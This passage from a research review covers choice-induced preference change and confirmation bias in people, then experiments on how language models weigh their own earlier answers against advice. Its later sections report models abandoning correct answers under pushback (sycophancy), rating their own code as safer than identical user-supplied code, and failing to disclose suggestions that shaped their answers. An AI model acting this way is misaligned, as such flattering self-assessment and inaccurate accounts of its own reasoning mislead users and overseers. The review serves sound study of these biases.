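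This artefact also reproduces the finer patterns that dissonance theory predicts and that had seemed to support it. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences. The spread was large after choices between similarly rated items and barely noticeable after easy choices. When both items were attractive, most of the spread came from a fall in the rejected item's rating, and when both were unattractive, from a rise in the chosen item's rating. This difference arises in the simulation because very high ratings are partly luck, so both attractive items tend to drop the second time they are rated, which hides the rise in the chosen one.

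The objection also applies to brain measurements. In *How choice reveals and shapes expected hedonic outcome*, Sharot, De Martino and Dolan (2009) scanned people while they imagined holidays in various places, before and after they chose between places they had rated alike. The caudate nucleus, a region involved in expecting rewards, responded more to the chosen places than to the rejected ones, and this difference grew after the choice. But brain activity is also a noisy measure of preference, so sorting the places by choice can create a similar shift. Izuma and Murayama include this experiment among those whose results need confirming with a better design. They make the same criticism of evidence that people with amnesia come to prefer what they chose even when they don't remember choosing it, since the artefact doesn't depend on memory.

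One reply is that the artefact may be small. *When Flexibility Is Stable* recounts Sagarin and Skowronski's argument that it shrinks as choices become more random. In the example, someone who chose between the albums by tossing a coin would show an average spread of zero. The reply is correct, but it doesn't establish how random people's choices between similarly rated items are.

Better experiments prevent the choice from revealing any preference. In one by Sharot and colleagues, nonsense strings of letters flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, while participants thought they were seeing and choosing between two holiday destinations. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to destinations a computer had chosen for them.

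A different solution is to measure the artefact and subtract it. Chen and Risen had some participants choose only after they had rated everything twice. The folk and jazz albums would still show a spread of 2 in this condition, even though no choice had been made before the second rating. If choosing has an effect, the spread should be larger when people choose after the first rating but before the second. Chen and Risen found no such difference in their first experiment. When they made the choice more important to participants, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Izuma and colleagues used the same control in a brain-imaging experiment and did find a larger spread, along with a matching change in the ventral striatum, a reward-related area.

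Izuma and Murayama combined four such experiments in a meta-analysis and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier meta-analysis of experiments with the traditional design had found 0.61. The four experiments were small and some were not significant individually, so the estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that more than half of the traditional effect was an artefact. In 2021, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman published a larger meta-analysis, restricted to designs that avoid the problem, and also concluded that choosing changes preferences.

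Some of the most convincing evidence comes from choice blindness. In a later experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people who were shown a face they had rejected, and accepted it as their own choice, tended to prefer it afterwards. Noisy ratings can't explain this, because their original choice suggests that they liked the other face more.

### Estimates that lean towards an earlier judgement

Judgments about the direction of moving dots are easier to check than preferences because they have a right answer. Jazayeri and Movshon (2007), in *A new perceptual illusion reveals mechanisms of sensory decoding*, showed six people a cloud of dots for one second, with a bar at the edge of the cloud marking a boundary. Participants first judged whether the dots were drifting clockwise or anticlockwise of the boundary. On about 30% of trials, they then pointed a line in the direction they thought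 the dots had drifted. The true direction was always within 22 degrees of the boundary.

Participants' estimates were biased away from the boundary, towards the side they had just chosen. The bias was larger when fewer dots moved together and when the true direction was close to the boundary, where people were least able to tell the two sides apart.

Jazayeri and Movshon think this comes from how the brain weights signals from its neurons, not from the choice itself. The most useful neurons for telling a slight clockwise drift from a slight anticlockwise one are those that respond best to directions somewhat further out on either side. If the brain gives these neurons extra weight for the first judgement and then reuses the weighted signal for the estimate, it will place the motion too far from the boundary. In support of this, two other people who judged only whether the dots moved towards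 the bar or in the opposite direction showed no such bias away from it.

Stocker and Simoncelli (2008), in *A Bayesian Model of Conditioned Perception*, instead attribute the lean to the commitment. An ideal observer with a noisy signal m would estimate the direction θ by considering both sides of the boundary, in proportion to how probable each is:

p(θ | m) = p(θ | m, clockwise) × p(clockwise | m) + p(θ | m, anticlockwise) × p(anticlockwise | m)

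In their model, someone who has answered "clockwise" sets the probability of clockwise to 1 and of anticlockwise to 0. Only the first part of the sum remains, without its weight:

p(θ | m) = p(θ | m, clockwise)

Suppose the signal suggests a drift of 2 degrees clockwise, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The probability that the drift is clockwise is then 58%. If it is clockwise, its average direction is about 9 degrees clockwise, and if it is anticlockwise, about 7 degrees anticlockwise. Weighting these averages by 58% and 42% gives 2 degrees clockwise. But a person who has committed to "clockwise" ignores the second possibility and estimates 9 degrees. The next table gives the estimate after a "clockwise" answer for other signals and leaves out the effect of the outer limit on the range of directions.

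| Signal | Precise signal (standard deviation 5°) | Vague signal (standard deviation 10°) |
|---|---|---|
| 2° clockwise | 4.8° | 8.8° |
| 15° clockwise | 15.0° | 16.4° |

In this self-consistency model, as in the experiment, the lean is greatest for weak motion near the boundary. A choice has more influence here than in Fleming and Daw's account, because the person reasons as though the choice were certainly right. Stocker and Simoncelli accept that this makes estimates less accurate, but suggest that it keeps a person's view of the world stable and saves them the effort of tracking possibilities already rejected.

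Luu and Stocker (2018), in *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, tested the assumption directly, using tilted lines instead of moving dots. Five people first judged which side of a boundary the lines tilted to, and then estimated the tilt. In a separate experiment, a cue told the same people the correct side in advance, so they didn't have to judge it. Their estimates were about equally biased in both experiments. They apparently treated their own judgement, which was sometimes wrong, much like a fact they had been told.

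Participants' estimates also contradicted their judgements on only about 4% of trials, which Luu and Stocker could explain by wrong button presses and unsteady hands. Participants' memory of the lines had faded by the time they made the estimate, so the model predicts that they would have contradicted themselves much more often, especially near the boundary, if they had estimated afresh from that memory.

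Evidence from Zamboni and colleagues, which Luu and Stocker reanalysed, is hard to reconcile with Jazayeri and Movshon's original explanation. Just before participants gave their estimates, the experimenters moved the boundary by six degrees. Participants did not notice, but their estimates moved with it. If the weighting of neurons had been fixed while participants watched the dots, moving the boundary afterwards would not have had this effect. The experiment also did not ask participants to choose a side, so people may commit to one without being prompted. Luu and Stocker concede that a modified version of Jazayeri and Movshon's account might still fit their own three experiments.

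Stocker and Simoncelli suggest that self-consistency might also explain why people rate an appliance more highly after choosing it. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the data they cite come from Brehm's design and so give it little support.

### Unequal weighting of later evidence

In these experiments, people estimated something they had already seen. A bias in how people treat new evidence is more serious, because it can keep them from discovering a mistake.

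Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, showed people two clouds of moving dots in succession and asked for the average direction of both. On the trials they analysed, participants also judged after the first cloud whether it was drifting clockwise or anticlockwise of a line. The second cloud's direction was independent of the first, so it sometimes agreed with the judgement and sometimes contradicted it. A later paper from the same group, *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, writes the final estimate as

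estimate = w₁ × (first direction) + w₂ × (second direction) + noise

and defines confirmation bias as the difference between w₂ when the second direction agrees with the choice and w₂ when it doesn't. If the weights were 0.6 and 0.4, for example, a second cloud drifting 10 degrees to the chosen side would move the estimate by 6 degrees, and one drifting 10 degrees to the other side by only 4.

As a group, the ten participants gave more weight to evidence that agreed with their choice than to evidence that contradicted it. The first cloud showed no such difference. The effect was stronger when the researchers sorted trials by the participant's answer than when they sorted them by the true direction of the first cloud, so the choice mattered more than what people had seen. Some participants also showed a constant lean towards the chosen side, as in the estimation experiments, but this could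 not fully explain the results. Talluri and colleagues found the same bias in 21 people who averaged two sequences of eight numbers and judged after the first whether its mean was above 50. They compare the effect to selective attention, with the choice acting as a cue about what to attend to.

Confidence seems to strengthen the bias. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues, 2020), 28 participants judged the direction of a burst of moving dots, rated their confidence, saw a second burst and then judged again. The researchers raised confidence without improving accuracy by increasing the number of dots that moved in each of the two directions. This raised confidence by only 2.4 percentage points on average, but participants whose confidence rose more also tended to show a larger drop in changes of mind (a correlation of −0.69).

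Confident people might have a good reason to change their minds less often, because a first choice based on strong evidence should take more evidence to overturn. In the accumulation model, they would start the second decision closer to the bound for their original choice. A biased person would instead add up new evidence at a different rate depending on whether it agreed with that choice. In a second experiment with 23 people, Rollwage and colleagues found both effects, but the change in rate was larger.

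In a third experiment, they measured the magnetic fields that brain activity produces in 25 people. They trained a classifier on activity during the first burst to predict whether people would answer "left" or "right", then applied it to activity during the second burst to see how quickly the brain moved towards either answer. After a confident choice, the brain responded more strongly to supporting evidence and hardly at all to contrary evidence, whereas its responses to the two were more equal after an unconfident choice.

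This experiment has a weakness that the one by Talluri and colleagues avoids. The second burst always moved in the same direction as the first, so it contradicted a participant's choice only when that choice was wrong. Comparing agreeing with contrary evidence therefore also compares correct choices with errors, which may differ in other ways.

This experiment also leaves unclear whether the brain failed to register the contrary evidence or registered it but didn't use it. Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, used similar recordings to find out. Thirty people watched twelve small discs appear one after another and estimated the centre of the distribution their positions were drawn from. After six discs, they judged whether this centre was to the left or right of a line. The next two discs influenced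 the final estimate more if they agreed with that judgement, but this difference disappeared for later discs.

Visual areas of the parietal cortex carried about as much information about the contrary discs as about the agreeing ones, but less of the information about the contrary discs went into the final estimate. The brain had therefore recorded the contrary evidence but underused it, although the statistical support for equal recording was weak in trials where people made their own choice. Park and colleagues infer that incentives or training might reduce the bias, since the information is still available, but they did not test this.

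On other trials, people made no judgement and instead saw a cue that indicated the correct side 75% of the time. The cue biased them in the same way, but less strongly. Any belief about the answer may therefore distort how people use later evidence, and their own choice may do so especially strongly. Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2021), in *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference*, similarly trace the bias to the way the brain approximates a difficult calculation. They also note that early evidence dominated in some experiments and late evidence in others, even though the tasks seemed equivalent.

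Outside the laboratory, people also decide what to look at. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* reports that after a simple visual choice, people spent more of their sampling on the option they had chosen. This biased sampling influenced their next choice, but only when they were free to decide what to look at. Experiments in which everyone sees the same evidence may therefore understate how strongly people favor what they have already chosen.

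### When confirmation bias can help

Rollwage and Fleming (2021) argue in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition* that confirmation bias can help people whose confidence is accurate, because they ignore contrary evidence mainly when they are right and remain open to it when they are wrong. This benefit could help explain why the bias is so common.

They tested this with simulations in which an observer receives some evidence, makes a choice, receives more evidence and then decides again. An unbiased observer adds the two pieces of evidence as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favour of the chosen option). A biased observer multiplies the new evidence by 1 + b if it agrees with the first choice and by 1 − b if it doesn't, where b runs from 0 to 1. High values of b reduced accuracy from 85% to about 77%. The bias did the most harm when the first evidence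 was weak and the later evidence was reliable.

In the more realistic version, the strength of the bias depends on confidence, C:

weight on contrary evidence = 1 − b × 2(C − 0.5)

When b is 1, a person who is 95% confident gives contrary evidence a weight of 0.1, and one who is 50% confident gives it full weight. If confidence falls to 30%, the weight rises to 1.4, so the person is biased against their own choice. An observer that weighted evidence this way did better than one with a simple bias in every simulation. Its accuracy relative to an unbiased observer depended on how informative its confidence was, measured by the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. It did as well as the unbiased observer at a ratio of 1, was less accurate below 1, and was about 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate above 1.

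At ratios above 1, the advantage comes from information that affects confidence but did not affect the choice, such as the second signal in Fleming and Daw's account. Suppose the first evidence favours "right" by 3 to 1, and new evidence favours "left" by 4 to 1. The unbiased observer switches to "left". But suppose a second signal also supports "right", so that the observer is correctly 95% confident, or 19 to 1. The new evidence lowers the odds to 19 to 4, which still favour "right". The biased observer gives the contrary evidence a weight of only 0.1 and rightly stays with "right".

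But the unbiased observer in these simulations never uses the second signal in its final decision. If it did, it would also get 19 to 4 and stay with "right", without any bias. The simulations therefore show that confirmation bias can be a useful way to bring in information that would otherwise go unused, but not that it is better than weighing all the available information properly. Rollwage and Fleming's argument is strongest for a brain that can use its second signal to judge a choice but can't easily use it in the decision itself.

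The benefit disappears when something raises confidence without raising accuracy, as the extra dots did in the earlier experiment by Rollwage and colleagues. People then discount contrary evidence when they need it. The same applies when a single distortion affects both a choice and the confidence in it. Caziot and Mamassian (2021), in *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, biased what people perceived, using visual after-effects in one experiment and making some stimuli more common than others in another. Participants' confidence followed their distorted perceptions, so it did not help them detect the distortion. If confidence also controls how much weight people give new evidence, that evidence would be unlikely to correct someone who was confident and wrong in this way.

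## How language models treat their own earlier answers and contrary advice

People who are confident in a wrong choice tend to discount evidence that could correct them. It is hard to measure how much of this comes from having made the choice, because researchers cannot make people forget what they have just chosen. To test this in a language model, they can simply delete its answer from the conversation.

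*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested how a language model treats its earlier answer and another model's advice. In the first turn, Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and was right about 75% of the time. In the second turn, it was given the question again, with its first answer either shown or replaced by "xx". The prompt also described a fictional adviser, another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer replaced by "xx". Gemma then gave a final answer. Because the adviser was fictional, the researchers could combine any advice with any level of accuracy. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions.

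Nature Machine Intelligence published the study in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*. The preprint gives these rates at which Gemma changed its answer:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 12% | 0% |
| Agreeing | Almost 0% | 0% |
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12% is calculated from the other figures in its column and serves as a baseline. Gemma's second answer sometimes differs from its first because it chose its answers with some randomness and because small differences between prompts can affect the result. Showing Gemma its first answer eliminated these changes and more than halved how often it changed its answer after opposing advice.

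The researchers also used log-probabilities to calculate Gemma's confidence in its first answer, and rescaled this confidence to match the model's accuracy. It was almost exactly right on average when Gemma received no advice and the first answer was hidden. It was too high by 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the answer was shown.

Gemma had no good reason to become more confident when reminded of its first answer. In Fleming and Daw's second-order account, people can learn something from their own choice because they no longer have all of the signal that produced it. Gemma, however, can reread the question and recompute nearly the same probabilities. Its first answer was a random draw from those probabilities, so the reminder gives it almost no new information about where the city is.

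However, the 0.21 may not be a change in Gemma's estimate of its accuracy. The researchers measured confidence as the probability that Gemma would output each letter, and displaying a letter may raise that probability even if the estimate stays the same.

### Advice compared with a Bayesian benchmark

To judge whether Gemma gave advice the right weight, the researchers compared it with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule. If C is the confidence in the first answer and A is the adviser's accuracy, confidence after opposing advice should be

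C(1 − A) / [C(1 − A) + (1 − C)A]

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The probability that Gemma is right and the adviser is wrong is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, and the probability of the reverse is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. Gemma's confidence should therefore fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, and it should keep its answer. If the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence should rise to 90%.

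With its first answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the Bayesian amount after opposing advice and 1.095 times after agreeing advice. Applied to the example, these ratios give:

| Advice | Confidence before | Bayesian observer | Gemma at its average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Agreeing | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

With its confidence at 0.37, Gemma would switch to the other latitude, although its first answer was still more likely to be right. The ratio of 2.58 is an average, used here only as an illustration, and can't apply to every case. If an adviser who is right 90% of the time disagreed, the Bayesian observer's confidence would fall from 0.80 to 0.31, and a drop 2.58 times as large would take confidence below zero.

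Gemma's behaviour with weak advisers shows the overreaction without relying on this ratio. A Bayesian observer should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than its own first answer, so the confidence at which it becomes willing to switch equals the adviser's accuracy. The researchers estimated the level at which Gemma switched half of the time, using 10,000 questions per condition:

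| Adviser's accuracy | Bayesian threshold | Gemma's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is guessing, so its advice gives no useful information. Yet Gemma usually adopted that adviser's answer when confidence in its own answer was below 0.77. The shift at each threshold was steep, with Gemma nearly always switching below it and mostly keeping its answer above it. Confidence therefore influenced whether Gemma changed its mind, but the cut-off was far too high.

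When Gemma could see its first answer, two large errors nearly cancelled, because seeing the answer raised its confidence too much and opposing advice lowered it too much. After the researchers subtracted the average boost from seeing the answer, opposing advice still changed Gemma's confidence twice as much as Bayesian updating would. Without that subtraction, its final confidence was only 0.086 above the Bayesian level. If the researchers had always left the answer visible, as ordinary conversations do, they would have found fairly reasonable confidence and missed both errors.

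Three other models gave broadly similar results:

| Model | Changed after opposing advice, answer hidden | Changed after opposing advice, answer shown | Weight on opposing advice | Weight on agreeing advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.095 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not available | Not available |

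(The weights are multiples of the Bayesian amount with the first answer hidden. OpenAI did not provide the token probabilities needed to calculate them for o1-preview.)

GPT-4o is the exception. Without advice, it changed its answer 35.2% of the time when the answer was hidden and only 0.7% when it was shown, so it also tended to keep a visible answer. But once an adviser disagreed, seeing its own answer made it barely more likely to keep it. Its final confidence was 0.25 below the Bayesian level, whereas Gemma 3 12B's was slightly above, so which bias is stronger depends on the model.

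The researchers also fitted a statistical model to Gemma 3 12B's answers to four-option trivia questions, using only Gemma's initial confidence, the advice and whether the first answer was visible. The fitted model predicted Gemma's responses to multiple-choice maths problems well, so the pattern is not limited to questions about latitude, although both tests used the same kind of prompt.

### Copying, location and authorship

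Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma keeps a visible answer because it copies the answer without processing the question again. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers and 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it must have processed the question as well as the displayed answer. It could still rely on the displayed answer when it is unsure, as it often was about latitudes but never about even numbers.

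A second possibility is that models favour information in the prompt over facts stored during training. The displayed answer was in the prompt, while Gemma had to recall the latitudes. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed them in the prompt with their latitudes. Accuracy was 76%, close to that for real cities. Gemma changed its answer 17.2% of the time when the answer was shown and 33.2% when it was hidden. The bias was about as large as before, even though the prompt now contained all the relevant facts.

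In the third control, the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. The bias disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer on 33.2% of trials when it was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden. The researchers conclude that Gemma favours an answer because it is Gemma's own.

This is the most important of the three controls, but besides changing the author, the new prompt stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gave Gemma a reason to ignore the answer. The original prompt contained no such warning about Gemma's accuracy. A fairer comparison would make the same statement about both authors' accuracy. If Gemma still kept only the answers attributed to it, authorship would be the cause.

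### Answers in the model's turn and in the user's

Other experiments have changed who appears to have given an answer and then asked the model to rate it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer, placed either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. The researchers proposed all four options, so most of the "own" answers were ones the model would not have chosen, much like the swapped photographs in the choice-blindness experiments.

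The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. This table shows the average difference in percentage points for three ways of measuring confidence, along with a smaller test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| How the researchers measured confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
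| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise this ownership bias as up to 26% higher confidence. It varied widely between models, and on the phrase scale the difference was 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 46.1 for Qwen3 30B. The models had to state their confidence, which also addresses one doubt about the two-turn experiment, where a higher probability of repeating a letter could have been mistaken for higher confidence.

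The obvious remedy is to present a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right. On the multiple-choice questions, this reduced calibration error by an average of 10 to 26 points, but anything that made the models less confident would have improved their calibration. Only one of the four options was correct, so a well-calibrated model would have given them an average confidence of 25%. The models gave their "own" answers between 50% and 79%, depending on the measure. The remedy also reduced calibration error by 8 to 14 points on maths problems without answer options, so its benefit is not limited to multiple choice. Neither result shows that it makes models better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which error monitoring requires.

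The models were overconfident in users' answers as well as their own, and more so in their own. Even when the answers came from the user, the models' confidence in the four options added up to well over 100%. The difference between the two conditions alone couldn't show which was distorted, because a model could lower its rating of a user's answer if the user seemed to doubt it by asking how likely it was to be right.

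*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a related bias in practical work. Models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 tend to rate code and other actions as safer or more correct just after producing them than when the same work appears in a user's message. This resembles the self-correction blind spot, where models corrected an error more often in a user's message than in their own response. However, telling a model that it had produced the work made little difference to its ratings, whereas a few sentences about authorship removed the bias in the two-turn experiment. The warning about unknown accuracy could explain this conflict, but so could the difference in tasks, since models rated work in one study and chose a latitude in the other.

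Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, drew more directly on human memory research. They had 17 models choose between pairs of options with good and bad features, then say which option each feature had belonged to. Most models were more accurate about good features when these belonged to the option they had chosen. The descriptions were still in the conversation, so the models could have looked up every feature, unlike people in the original experiments. Smaller models were generally more biased, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. GPT models also tended to assign bad features to the option they had chosen, the reverse of the human bias.

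In a second task, 19 models chose between two candidates with equal numbers of good, bad and neutral characteristics, then interpreted the neutral ones. GPT-4o scored how favourable each interpretation was. On average, every model described the rejected candidate's neutral characteristics unfavourably, while most described those of the chosen candidate neutrally or favourably. Some models showed this pattern less strongly than the 284 university-educated people who completed the same task.

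This second result has the weakness that Chen and Risen identified in experiments on human preferences. If a model already rates some "neutral" characteristic as an advantage, it will tend to choose the candidate who has it and later describe it favourably. Researchers could avoid this by picking a candidate at random and telling the model that it had chosen that one.

### Rising confidence in debates

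Debates test whether models become less confident when they read good arguments against their position. For *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 three-round debates on policy questions among ten models. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances should add up to 100%.

| Debate | Average confidence after first speech | After last speech |
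|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Between two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Between two copies, told that each has a 50% chance | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished at least 75% confident of winning. People also start debates too confident. Prasad and Nguyen cite an average confidence of 65% for college debaters, though people's confidence varied much more than the models'.

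Part of the rise might come from the timing of the ratings. A model gave its rating right after writing a speech, before it could read its opponent's speech from the same round. By its final rating, it had seen three of its own speeches but only two of its opponent's. An ideal debater would allow for the missing speech, so the timing could contribute to the overconfidence but doesn't excuse it.

These results seem to contradict the two-turn experiment, where opposition reduced confidence too much, but the two setups differed. The debaters were assigned sides and told to win. An opponent in a debate is expected to disagree, so its disagreement is poor evidence of who is right. The adviser in the two-turn experiment had a stated accuracy and no reason to take a side. Models may therefore respond as much to the role a prompt gives the other party as to what that party writes. *Who Do LLMs Trust?*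 (2026) likewise reports that models give more weight to human experts' judgements than to those of other models.

### How people treat advice

People usually err in the opposite direction from Gemma with its answer hidden. In a typical experiment, people estimate some quantity, receive another person's estimate and then revise their own. Researchers measure the influence of the advice as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

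If someone first guesses 100, is advised that the answer is 200 and settles on 137, the weight given to the advice is 0.37. When two people are equally good at the task and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.5, because averaging cancels some of the errors. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) covers 129 datasets and more than 17,000 people. The average weight was 0.32 for advisers who seemed poor, 0.37 when there was no sign of their quality, and 0.48 for advisers who seemed good.

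These averages don't establish that people use advice badly, because a low weight is right when the adviser is worse than they are. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared 89 people with a Bayesian benchmark. Participants judged the direction of moving dots and rated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's judgement and confidence, and could revise their answer. They relied more on better advisers, but still gave too much weight to their own judgement and confidence. They also did this in a second experiment, in which participants were told how accurate and how well calibrated they and the adviser were.

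People may discount advice because they start from their first estimate and adjust too little, or because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* describes evidence against both explanations. People discount advice even when they receive it before seeing the task, and even in unfamiliar situations where they have few reasons of their own. So even if we could hide a person's first answer from them, they might not behave like Gemma.

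The condition in which Gemma could see its first answer matches these experiments most closely, since people remember theirs. In that condition, Gemma 3 12B ended slightly too confident in its original answer after opposing advice, erring in the same direction as people. GPT-4o's confidence ended far below the benchmark. The comparison is loose because people in most advice experiments could move part of the way towards the adviser, whereas the models had to keep or abandon their answer.

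Kumaran and colleagues also contrast their results with human confirmation bias, because the models gave contrary advice too much weight and people with the bias give it too little. They conclude that the models showed no confirmation bias under these conditions, but the experiment could only partly test for it. Human confirmation bias follows from a commitment to a choice, and a model whose answer was hidden had no information about what it had chosen. When the answer was visible, Gemma's confidence after agreeing advice was already above 0.9 on most trials, so the experiment could hardly show whether it gave such advice extra weight. The researchers leave open whether models show the bias in other settings.

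### Possible causes

Kumaran and colleagues attribute models' tendency to keep a visible answer to a drive for self-consistency, like the one Stocker and Simoncelli proposed for people. The original version of that model, in which people treat their choice as certainly right, would predict that Gemma ignores advice, but Gemma gave up its visible answer in 39.2% of cases when the adviser disagreed. A weaker version, in which the choice adds some unearned confidence, fits better. The bias would also need a different explanation in language models. Committing to a choice may save people the effort of keeping track of the alternatives, but a transformer processes the whole conversation again whether or not it commits.

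The bias could instead be a habit that models learn from text. Someone who writes "my answer is b" usually goes on to defend b, but feels free to reject someone else's answer. A model that had learned this pattern would keep answers that appear in its own turn and judge other models' answers on their merits, without any internal drive to be consistent. Human writing also contains many conversations in which an objection leads to a correction, which could explain why the models change their answers so readily when contradicted. This account predicts both biases with few extra assumptions, but that also makes it hard to refute.

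Training a model on a fairly narrow set of replies can change how readily it gives way to pushback. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that such training made a Llama 3.1 model change its answers after pushback much more often in each of three training runs. The training had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B or a small Gemma 4 model. A learned habit is therefore a plausible cause of giving way, but similar training does not produce that habit in every model.

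Chat training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, is another possible cause of ownership bias. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it raised calibration error by an average of 13 points, and that the chat format added almost 3 more. Chat training was therefore the main source of overconfidence in their experiments, but it is not necessarily the main source of ownership bias. Before chat training, a model has no turn of its own to hold an earlier answer. Researchers could instead write the two-turn experiment as a dialogue between two named people and give it to a model before and after chat training. If the model already favoured a speaker's earlier answer before chat training, when continuing that speaker's lines, the habit would have come from ordinary text.

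The most familiar explanation for why models abandon their answers is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, and people may prefer answers that agree with them. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that models often drop a correct answer after a brief challenge, but notes that a user who objects may be pointing out a real mistake.

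Sycophancy can't explain ownership bias, since a sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answer than in its own. Kumaran and colleagues also argue that sycophancy should make models overweight agreeing and opposing advice alike, whereas the models substantially overweighted only opposing advice. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the ratios of 2.58 and 1.095 make the asymmetry seem much larger than it is. Confidence that starts at 0.80 can fall much further than it can rise. If Gemma overreacted equally to both kinds of advice, measured in log-odds, an overreaction that lowered its confidence from 0.80 to 0.37 after disagreement would raise it to about 0.97 after agreement, which is only 1.6 times the Bayesian increase. The observed 1.095 is still lower than 1.6, so some asymmetry may be real.

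Evidence suggests that models also overreact when there is nobody to please. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models proposed experiments, received the results and decided what to try next. All of them gave too much weight to the new data and too little to their earlier beliefs, especially at the first update. A general tendency to overweight new information could therefore explain some of Gemma's response to advice, but it would not explain why agreeing advice had so little extra effect, or why a model's own answer, which is older than the advice, is so persuasive.

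*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of how models update. It finds that large models roughly follow Bayes' rule when they weigh the arguments in a simulated trial, and that their beliefs correlate moderately with the ideal ones. Smaller models did worse. Telling the models to update in a Bayesian way did not remove the remaining errors.

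A model that changes its answer after an objection may have found a real mistake or may simply have given way, and asking it why is unlikely to settle which. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether eleven frontier models could tell if a user's suggestion had influenced their answer. The score averages a model's accuracy on suggestions that had influenced it and on those that had not, so guessing gives 0.50. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, and most failed to disclose the suggestions that had influenced them. Special training raised the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.86, so this ability can be at least partly learned.

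## Tests that separate error monitoring from imitation

A model's own account of why it changed an answer is poor evidence, so researchers need experiments in which error monitoring and imitation would produce different results. Genuine monitoring requires a signal inside the model that tracks whether its own answers are wrong. The signal must carry information that an outside reader could not work out from the text. It must also cause the revision, so that changing the signal changes what the model does next.

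Researchers dispute the requirement about outside readers. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, defend a version of it for introspection, a system's access to its own internal states. On their definition, a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes up, reads the thermometer and reports a fever. The report is true and concerns the person's own body, but anyone else in the room could have made it by reading the thermometer.

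This is a reasonable standard for private self-knowledge, but it is too strict for useful error monitoring, since an author who rereads a draft can find mistakes that an editor would also have found. Whether the knowledge is private still matters in practice, because if an outside reader does just as well, a developer could use a separate checking model instead.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require a model not only to have private information but also to represent something about its own states, such as "this answer was a guess". They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size. The rule would detect tampering reliably without representing the activations as the model's own. This distinction matters for claims about self-awareness but less for error monitoring, where a rule that responded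 to wrong answers and triggered corrections would be enough.

### A precedent in research on animals

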